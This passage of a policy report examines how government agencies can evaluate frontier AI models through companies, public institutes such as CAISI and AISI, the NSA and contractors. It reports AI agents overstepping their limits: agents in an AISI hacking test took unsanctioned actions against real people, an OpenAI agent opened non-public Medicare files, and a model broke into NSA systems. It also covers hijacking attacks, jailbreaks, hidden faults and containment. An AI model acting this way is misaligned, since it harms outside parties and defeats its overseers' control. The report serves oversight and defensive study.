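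| Forward-deployed engineers | Expert help with real tasks | Any skill its employees have not learned |

### The dispute over Claude

The main test so far of relying on AI companies is the US government's dispute with Anthropic. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on its internal platform GenAI.mil, and asked the company to permit all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

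Anthropic's reasons were partly technical. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Testers can check such a claim by giving the model realistic targeting problems and counting its mistakes. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, a claim that testing the model could not settle.

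On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" in a meeting with Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth said that otherwise he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. A supply-chain risk is a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage, spying or similar interference, and the label lets a department exclude the supplier from contracts.

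Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies that already depended on them, like the Pentagon, six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. Even so, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote to Amodei on March 4 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

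Anthropic sued on March 9 and had to bring two cases because of the two laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

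In Washington, the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers interference by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Two of the three appeals judges therefore thought a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The third thought the second law also required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

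As a result, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, while the California ruling still blocks the broader measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018.

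Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, supports the Pentagon with the serious argument that a military cannot plan around a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. A commander needs to know before an operation whether he can use a system. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

### Engineers at the NSA and a sudden loss of access

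While the Pentagon fought Anthropic in court, other officials wanted its newest model, Mythos. Amodei met White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together on it. In June the Financial Times reported that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. They were adapting Mythos and guiding its use for offensive hacking, according to TechSpot. The NSA's arrangement was exempt from the ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations.

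On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It believed the order was prompted by a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*.

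The order affected more of the government than its wording suggests. Later that month it affected the NSA, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The government then let more than 100 approved American institutions, including some agencies, use Mythos 5 again, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Mythos 5 Gets Partial U.S. Approval After Export-Control Dispute*. The government has since lifted the restrictions that affected the NSA.

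Much of this story comes from unnamed sources, and the evidence for its parts varies.

| Event | Stated openly | Reported by news outlets, or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| NSA's use of Mythos | Anthropic told the California court that government partners had access | Current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using it experimentally |
| Anthropic's engineers at the NSA | Nothing; the NSA would neither confirm nor deny it | The number of engineers, their work and the use of Mythos for offensive hacking |
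| Export order of June 12 | Anthropic announced it, and a US official confirmed the letter | Amazon's talks with officials about the jailbreak |
| NSA's loss of Mythos 5 | Anthropic's shutdown for all customers | That parts of the NSA lost access |
| Mythos breaking into NSA systems | Senator Mark Warner said that the NSA's director had told him of it | No agency has confirmed it |
| Pentagon's move away from Anthropic | Michael said in September that it was about 90 percent complete on classified systems | How well the replacements work |

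Warner claimed that Mythos had broken into almost all of the NSA's classified systems within hours during an authorized exercise. If true, this would be a strong reason for the NSA to work with Anthropic, since no other source could have shown it this weakness so early. But the claim is second-hand, and Warner did not say how much help the model had.

### What the agency's own staff could have changed

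In-house expertise, however good, could not have restored the NSA's access to Mythos 5, because that required a government decision and Anthropic held the model. It would have helped in judging whether the order was sensible and in continuing the work without the model.

The order depended on a technical judgment about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it narrow and said other companies' models had similar weaknesses. Amazon researchers had found flaws in the model, and Amazon raised concerns with the government before the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic but also competes with it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic. Officials therefore needed someone without a stake in the answer who could repeat the attack, see what it made the model do and try it on rival models.

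They may have had such people, since CAISI staff were holding technical meetings at the time. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported that the White House's cyber office was about to lose its head of policy, which would further deplete the administration's technical expertise.

Testers could also have judged possible replacements. Michael told reporters in September that soldiers using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Users' impressions are useful, but people can prefer a model that writes fluently and misses more. One official told Vincent that he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. He blamed the government platform, which did not let him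 build agents or connect the model to his email, so his experience does not show that Claude was the better model.

A fair comparison gives both models the same tools and enough tasks. Suppose the old model gets 90 percent of its summaries right and a substitute gets 86 percent. If each has done 100 separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points.

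The 4-point gap could easily be luck. With 2,000 tasks each, the standard error would fall to about 1 point, and a gap that size would very probably be real. Someone then has to decide whether four more bad summaries per hundred are acceptable, which depends on how the agency uses the summaries.

The agency also has to know where it uses the model. On March 2, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to identify their dependencies and find alternatives. A team that already had a list of its dependencies, with test tasks for each system, could have started comparing substitutes immediately.

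The Pentagon's experience also gives some support to relying on companies. In March it told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by September 1. On September 10, Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Maven had switched months before. The department moved most of its classified work to other suppliers within about half a year. Nobody has published how much of the checking its own employees did or how many errors the change caused, so the value of in-house testers in this case is uncertain. Any benefit would probably be a faster and safer switch, since the Pentagon was able to switch in any case.

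### Several suppliers and no off switch

Michael said the Pentagon's dependence on a single model was a mistake regardless of its quarrel with Anthropic. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, calls for several suppliers to avoid a repeat. It also requires contract terms ensuring that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that agencies rely on, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Nguyen reads this as a ban on changes made without the government's knowledge and approval.

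Having several suppliers helps most when the risks of losing them are independent. Suppose an agency has three suppliers and a 10 percent chance each year of losing any given one. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same year is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a single event that cuts off all three, such as an export order covering every frontier model, the total rises to about 2.1 percent. The danger is greater for a British or French agency that buys American models, because the June order targeted foreigners. Open-weight models are a partial hedge, since nobody can withdraw a copy that the agency already holds.

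The memorandum could also reduce the number of suppliers, because it tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in his part of Nguyen and Horowitz how the country benefits from losing a leading company's talent and technology. Changing suppliers also may not remove the restrictions that started the dispute. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

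The ban on disabling or altering a system is sensible, but checking that a company complies is much harder than getting it to sign. The Anthropic dispute shows how badly such a check can go. In a memo of March 2, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added new data. Anthropic answered that a deployed model does not change, that the company had no access to it, and that a new version means replacing the whole model. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and later dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

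The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested each new Claude model before approving it. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's file did not explain why this testing would miss drift or hidden biases. An agency therefore needs people who can test models and leaders who consult them before making a technical accusation.

To enforce the clause, technical staff have to examine the whole system the model runs in. They can trace its network connections to see whether the supplier has a way in, and check who has administrator rights. They can also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights on delivery and compare it later, since changing even one number in the file changes the fingerprint. But the model's behavior can change while the weights stay the same, if someone edits its standing instructions, a filter or a tool it uses. The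 staff have to record those too and repeat their tests after every change.

None of these checks finds a fault that the company trained into the model before delivery, on purpose or by accident. The D.C. Circuit had a similar concern. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. But every AI company trains its own models, so excluding one company does not remove this risk.

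Testing reduces it only partly. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 prompts of the kind that testers write, 10,000 tests have a chance of only

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5 percent

of finding it. It takes about 300,000 tests to reach 95 percent, and even that will not reveal a fault triggered by a phrase no tester would think to type. Good testers improve the odds by choosing prompts where trouble is likely. For the most dangerous uses, an agency may still have to limit what the model can do without a person's approval.

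### Waiting for the company to report

Relying on AI companies is hardest to defend when a company has to report its own failure. A case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how slow such reporting can be. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on September 10.

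Even if the agent opened the files on the last day of June, the government did not hear about it until 72 days later. OpenAI itself did not know for at least the first month, so honesty alone could not have prevented the whole delay. OpenAI then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. It may have needed some of that time to establish the facts, but meanwhile the government had no warning from the company that would have prompted it to secure the files or look for similar cases.

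A contract that sets a deadline for reports can shorten the second delay. The first will shorten only if someone at the company or at the office that holds the files notices the agent's activity sooner. Ordinary network defenders may be able to do this from their own access records. An AI tester can help them tell an agent from a human intruder and work out what else it might have tried.

The companies can reply that governments do not have to rely entirely on what they say. Outside evaluators examine some models before release, and outside investigators looked into the break-in by OpenAI agents at the software company Hugging Face in July. Companies also publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known faults. OpenAI supports federal testing, and in October it backed a requirement for annual independent audits in California. A month later the state's attorney general sued the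 company over its testing practices. OpenAI calls the suit unfair.

These are real checks, and an agency should use them before paying for its own. But the company usually decides what an evaluator may see and for how long. It also writes the system card for the public, so the card cannot cover tests that use an agency's secrets. An agency needs at least one person who can read the card and notice which tests are missing.

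Companies also have a commercial reason to be honest, since a customer who catches them in a lie may leave and tell others. This works if

*p* × *H* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of being caught, *H* is the harm to the company if that happens, and *G* is what it gains by keeping quiet. If exposure would cost $500 million and silence is worth $20 million, the company should be honest as long as it thinks the chance of being caught is above 4 percent. Where nobody outside can check, *p* may be close to zero, and even a very large *H* will not help much. Spot checks by the agency's own testers would raise *p*.

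Losing the government's trust can do a company great harm. Anthropic feared that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it in alarm. But it had told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, the kind of warning that a customer without testers most needs from a supplier. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority traced the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term. On either account, Anthropic was not in trouble for hiding a fault, and other companies may now hesitate to tell the Pentagon what their models cannot safely do. An agency that relies on them would have no way to find out for itself.

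## Relying on public AI institutes

A public AI institute has no models to sell and can serve many agencies at once. If an institute were skilled, quick and willing to take requests, an agency might need very few testers of its own. The main examples are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### Small bodies that depend on consent

Britain's AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after issuing its 2023 executive order on AI. Since the president's September order on terminology, its official name has been the Center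 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but most of its published work carries the older name.

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere have signed memoranda with the government committing them to work with UK AISI, which also has a research partnership with Google DeepMind. The American government may be unable to demand more without a new law. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that existing national security statutes give the government no obvious basis for making companies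 submit their models (*Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, 2026).

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That implies about $80 million for AISI. The Washington think tank IFP puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million to carry out all its AI readiness assignments. The $10 million and $15 million figures may count different things, but both are small for a body meant to serve the whole government.

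CAISI has six teams, and none was hiring at the end of September, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISI*. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* reported in early 2026 that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, had lost more than 700 positions since the start of 2025. AISI has had more room to recruit. In 2025 it advertised technical posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, which is good pay for the British civil service but well below what a senior researcher can earn at an AI company.

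Both institutes have ties to the security agencies. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts on AI and national security from across government. Its members comment on evaluations, and evaluators from other agencies may take part in the tests. The NSA's AI Security Center also works with CAISI on evaluations, according to Horizon. In Britain, the director of GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, joined the advisory board of the government taskforce that became AISI. AISI also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

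### How a pre-release test runs

The company and the institute first agree on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they will have it, and who may see the results. The choice of version matters because companies often keep training a model until shortly before release, so testers may examine a slightly different version from the one released.

They also have to settle how much access the testers get.

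| Access | What testers can learn | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, as a customer | How the product behaves and whether its safeguards hold | Abilities that the safeguards hide |
| Safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who stole it or got past its defenses | How hard those defenses are to get past |
| The model's written reasoning | Whether it recognized the test, cheated or gave up early | Anything it worked out without writing it down |
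| The design of the safeguards | Where the defenses are weakest | How long an outsider would need to find the weakness |

According to NIST, companies frequently give models with reduced or removed safeguards to CAISI. OpenAI also gave such a model to AISI in 2025, and let AISI's testers read the reasoning of the separate model that monitors conversations for dangerous content.

The testers then choose their tasks. The simplest are questions with known answers. Hacking tests often use a deliberately flawed program on an isolated machine, and the model succeeds if it retrieves a hidden piece of text. The most realistic tests use a range, a simulated network of many computers that the model has to work its way through. Testers keep at least some of these tasks secret.

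Next, the testers build the set-up that lets the model act, with a command line, hacking tools and a way to keep notes. To check the set-up, they can run an older model whose score is known. If that model does worse than before, something in the set-up is probably broken. They also tune the set-up on practice tasks that they leave out of the final score.

The main runs can take up much of the time. Suppose the testers have 150 tasks and try each ten times, once with the safeguards on and once with them off, for 3,000 runs in all. If a run takes four hours on average and the testers can do 50 at once, they need

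3,000 × 4 / 50 = 240 hours,

or ten days. If they then discover that a tool was failing and have to start again, they have used 20 of the 30 days that the June order allows.

After the runs, the testers read the records, because a score alone can mislead. A model may fail because it refused the task, or pass because it found the answer key. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. Checking only the final booking would miss the mistake. The testers then report to the company, which may fix a fault and send the model back for more testing.

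### What the tests have found

Some of the clearest results come from 2025, when both institutes tested the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic. CyberScoop reported, citing OpenAI, that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. But CAISI's testers combined them with a hijacking attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and took control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

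At Anthropic, the institutes' testers found a way to bypass the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and the company restructured its defenses in response. These are the companies' own accounts, so they probably overrepresent problems that the companies could fix. They are still good evidence that outsiders with deep access find faults that a company's own testers have missed.

CAISI and AISI helped analyze a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, participants hijacked every model at least once, but some far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but the reverse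 was not true. An agency with little time could therefore start with attacks that have already worked on a highly resistant model.

AISI's best-known hacking test is a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can turn a model that almost never finishes the range into one that usually does. If the steps are independent, a model with a 90 percent chance of passing each one would finish about 3 percent of the time, while a model with a 99 percent chance would finish about 72 percent of the time.

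In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to finish this range, in three of ten attempts. Those successes show that the model can do it, but with so few attempts its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. The range also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the test provides little evidence of how the model would perform against a well-guarded network. Even so, it gave governments an independent assessment of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries wanted to learn from AISI's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

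CAISI has published more about Chinese models than about any others. In September 2025 it reported that agents based on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents based on American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. An agency deciding whether a contractor may use DeepSeek can act on these figures without repeating the whole study.

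Later results give less reason for complacency about China. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI found its overall abilities similar to those of an American model released six months earlier, and its hacking abilities similar to those of one released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also seemed to resist hijacking and jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, according to NIST (2026), though anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards.

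CAISI compares models over time on a scale where each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves half of the tasks, a model 200 points ahead should solve about 76 percent, and one 400 points ahead about 91 percent. The scale lets CAISI combine many tests into one number, but an agency that cares about one ability, such as reading Persian, needs the result for that ability.

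CAISI might play down America's rivals, since part of its job is to uphold American dominance in standards. Its praise for GLM-5.2 is some evidence against this, and the British and American governments can also check each other. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concludes from joint tests of hacking ability that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed the leading American models. The institutes published it within 11 days of the model's launch, before the planned release of its weights.

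The institutes also borrow expertise. On October 28 the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. It was the first test produced under a research agreement with CAISI signed in February 2025. CAISI chose the subject, and Scale had the capacity to build the test. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), Scale tested about 30 frontier models, and the best answered about 67 percent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous. Publication came 20 months after the agreement, which suggests that good tests take time to build, even for a company that specializes in them.

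### Agents that attacked real targets

Skilled testers at public institutes can also cause harm. On August 4, 2026, UK AISI disclosed in a notice that agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and AISI changed its test procedures afterwards, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

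The tests covered seven models and 122 runs, and in 10 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Gollop wiki's *Entity*, a personal site and so a weak source, attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If that is right, testing Mythos 5 is more dangerous than the overall rate of about 8 percent of runs suggests, and testing most of the other models is less so.

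Even at 8 percent, a tester who does 30 similar runs has more than a 90 percent chance of at least one incident. Telling an agent to stay within the test is not enough. Testers should block all outside connections except those the task needs, use fake accounts and targets, and have a person or system that the agent can't control watch the run and be able to stop it. NIST has since announced CAISI guidance on preparing for and responding to such incidents.

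This episode weakens the case for relying entirely on an institute, but it does not make in-house testing look safer. AISI had been testing models for more than two and a half years, and a new agency team would probably make more mistakes at first. A classified network with no internet connection would protect outsiders, but an agent that escapes containment there can still reach the agency's own systems, which may be worse.

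### A halt on publication and a search for a director

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had ordered CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI continue and to allow publication as far as possible. In his letter (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), he credits CAISI's published work with warning businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models and helping outside researchers improve their tests.

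The halt was not complete, since reports on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, came out in July. CAISI's guidance on incidents and Scale's chemistry test followed before November, when the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Most likely, CAISI still issues advice and helps partners with their work but no longer tells the public how American models perform in its tests.

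An agency with security clearances can still ask CAISI for its findings, so the halt in publication affects it less than it affects a bank or a university. But when an institute publishes its methods, outside researchers can point out a badly designed task or a model that found a shortcut. An agency that receives an unpublished finding has to look for these faults itself, which requires testers.

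CAISI has also lacked steady leadership. The government removed Collin Burns as director within days of hiring him in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop*. A Commerce official said Fall's appointment was always temporary and the department expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

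Meanwhile, control has been moving toward the White House. On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

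Supporters of the change think it could bring CAISI more influence and money. Critics fear that officials will soften or bury findings that embarrass the companies or the president. Both could be right. The change may make little difference to most routine tests, but an agency that relies on CAISI has reason to worry when a finding would delay a model that the White House wants released.

### Should the NSA or a civilian body do the testing?

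Executive Order 14409 shifted American testing of AI models' hacking ability from CAISI toward the NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered. The director also decides when to share assessments with AI companies and researchers, according to Budd's letter. The government may help choose the trusted partners who get early access to a model.

One argument for having the NSA test frontier models is that a realistic test of hacking ability may use secret material, such as undisclosed software flaws, foreign spies' current methods or copies of military networks. CAISI's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its agreements with companies also allow testing in classified settings. The NSA already has the networks, security clearances and professional hackers for this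 work. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the page for its renamed AI Security Center, claims deep technical expertise and extensive knowledge of threats, but outsiders cannot easily judge the agency's skill in testing frontier models.

A case from December shows where the NSA is hard to replace. American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office assessed the discoveries with the companies and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). Few public bodies could have made that judgment without the NSA's mathematicians. The agencies did not name the affected systems, presumably to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

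OpenAI and others want the testing to stay with a civilian agency, partly because the NSA has a reason to keep the flaws it finds secret. It protects American networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and a flaw is useful for spying only until someone repairs it. For years the NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret so that it could use it. Someone stole the tool it had built to exploit the flaw, and in 2017 attackers used that tool to spread the WannaCry virus, which disrupted British hospitals. If an AI model finds hundreds of such flaws during a test, the NSA will be tempted to keep them secret too. It has reportedly already used Mythos in its own hacking operations, so the conflict of interest is not just hypothetical.

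The need for companies' trust is another reason to put this expertise in a civilian institute. A company may hesitate to give an unprotected model to an agency that could use it for espionage, and its foreign customers may object. A civilian body that works closely with the NSA can still face this distrust. In 2013, leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a weakness into a method for generating random numbers that NIST had published as a standard. NIST withdrew the method the next year, but the affair damaged its reputation for independence.

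Open review is a weaker argument for relying on civilian institutes than it was a year ago. Outsiders can check an institute's methods only if its superiors allow it to publish. While the halt on publishing results lasts, CAISI has one of the NSA's main disadvantages, that outsiders cannot check its work, without the NSA's secrets or staff. Britain's arrangement seems better in this respect, because AISI has close ties to GCHQ but still publishes many of its findings, including embarrassing ones about its own tests.

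Budd wants the NSA and CAISI to work together. A sensible division would be for CAISI to test general hacking ability with unclassified tasks and publish its methods, while the NSA runs secret tasks on the same model. With only 30 days available, the two could work in parallel, and a large gap between their results would suggest that one of them had made a mistake. However, this would split a small supply of testers. Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell told SecureWorld that it was unclear which agency had the expertise and staff to keep up at all. He suggested that the companies contribute money and people to an independent body, like the one American nuclear operators created after the Three Mile Island accident. Such a body could afford more testers, but it would bring back some of the dependence on industry that a public institute avoids.

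The NSA has a stronger case than public institutes for running tests that require secret information. Its case for deciding alone which models are dangerous is weaker, because it may want to use the same abilities it is judging. A second opinion from people with no such interest would be worth the extra testers.

### Missions, networks and deadlines

Even an excellent institute would not test most of what an agency needs to know. CAISI concentrates on hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and on comparing American and foreign models. A military intelligence office may care more about whether a model confuses two units with similar names or leaves a doubtful source out of a summary.

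CAISI could not take on such work for everyone. It had done about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month if they began with its first company agreements in August 2024. The Pentagon alone has agreements with eight AI companies. If each released three new versions a year and the department tested every version for only five uses, it would need 120 tests a year. That is about five times CAISI's annual output, though some of the tests would be much smaller than a full pre-release evaluation.

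An agency's system may also differ from the one an institute tests. Claude Gov has fewer restrictions than the commercial Claude, so an agency can learn little about its own model from a finding that the commercial one refuses a request. Even with the same weights, a model on a classified network may have different tools and standing instructions, and access to files that someone who hijacked it would want to steal. An institute can teach the agency how to test its own system, but someone with access to the network has to run the tests.

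Some of the evaluation work for buyers is easier to share. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to support evaluations at the point of purchase for USAi, a government AI platform. An agency that uses a model to write unclassified letters or software could rely largely on these tests and spend its own effort elsewhere.

Deadlines are a harder problem. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that the institutes can work quickly when they prioritize something. But a commander who must decide the same day whether to trust a system cannot order CAISI or AISI to drop its other work, and may not be able to show the institute's staff what went wrong. A written agreement could reserve some of the institute's time for emergencies. It would be most useful to an agency whose own staff can preserve the records and describe the fault clearly.

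Agencies outside the United States also risk losing their public institute's access to American models. As written, the June 12 export order would have cut off AISI's British testers too. AISI was testing Mythos 5 again by the summer, but only because the American government and Anthropic allowed it. A British or French agency that relies on a public institute to understand American models therefore depends on the American government and the developer to permit testing, as well as on the institute's skill.

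The TRAINS arrangement offers agencies the most, because their own evaluators can take part in CAISI's tests. They can see an unreleased model, learn how experienced testers set up a run and suggest tasks based on what they know of foreign hackers. They can then repeat the relevant parts on their agency's own network with classified material. Agencies that employ no evaluators have nobody to send, so they get the least from the shared institute.

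## Relying on national laboratories, contractors, think tanks and cleared advisers

An agency that employs no evaluators can still have outsiders work under its direction, including national laboratories, testing firms, think tanks and individual experts with security clearances. They differ in how well they know frontier models, how much of the agency's work they may see and how quickly they can help. The speeds below are rough judgments.

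| Source | What it does best | Who pays | What it may see | How fast it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National laboratories and federal research centers | Tests that need secrets or large computers | Mostly the government | Classified work, under a government sponsor | Days under an existing agreement, otherwise months |
| Testing firms and non-profits | Running models and reading the records of what they did | AI companies, agencies or donors | What the client or AI company opens to them | Usually weeks |
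| Think tanks | Policy, organization, crisis exercises | Donors, companies and governments | Mostly public material and interviews | Days for a conversation, months for a study |
| Cleared advisers and reservists | Urgent help from people with current skills | The agency or their regular employer | The secrets they need for the task | Hours to days, if the agency has prepared |

### Laboratories that contractors run for the government

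The government owns most of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, but contractors run them. A Honeywell subsidiary manages Sandia, for example, and a partnership that includes the University of California manages Los Alamos. The scientists work for the contractor, so federal pay scales don't apply to them, and many stay for decades. The department sets the mission and pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. If it is unhappy with the management, it can replace the contractor, and most of the scientists keep their jobs.

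Using outside organizations is a compromise between doing the work in-house and buying it. The Manhattan Project, which Williamson used as his example of work that the government had to do itself, relied on contractors. The University of California ran the laboratory at Los Alamos and the chemical company DuPont built the plutonium reactors at Hanford, while the government controlled the project's goals, funding and secrets.

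Most of the laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a class that also includes MITRE, Lincoln Laboratory at MIT and parts of the RAND Corporation. Federal rules let a sponsoring agency show such a center more sensitive government and company data than it would show an ordinary contractor. In return, the center must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private firms for government work. These rules make the centers well suited to testing, since a center with no product to sell can see both the agency's files and a supplier's trade secrets.

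In their report on surge capacity, LawAI and IAPS judge that centers such as MITRE and RAND are probably the easiest outside source of AI expertise for the government to use soon, because many of their employees already have clearances and contracts are already in place. One interviewee said the national laboratories had more AI expertise than people generally realize, but that the laboratories also had trouble recruiting. However, the laboratories' staff tend to know more about weapons, materials and supercomputers than about training frontier models. An agency should ask which staff would do its work, since a famous laboratory may have only a few people with the right experience.

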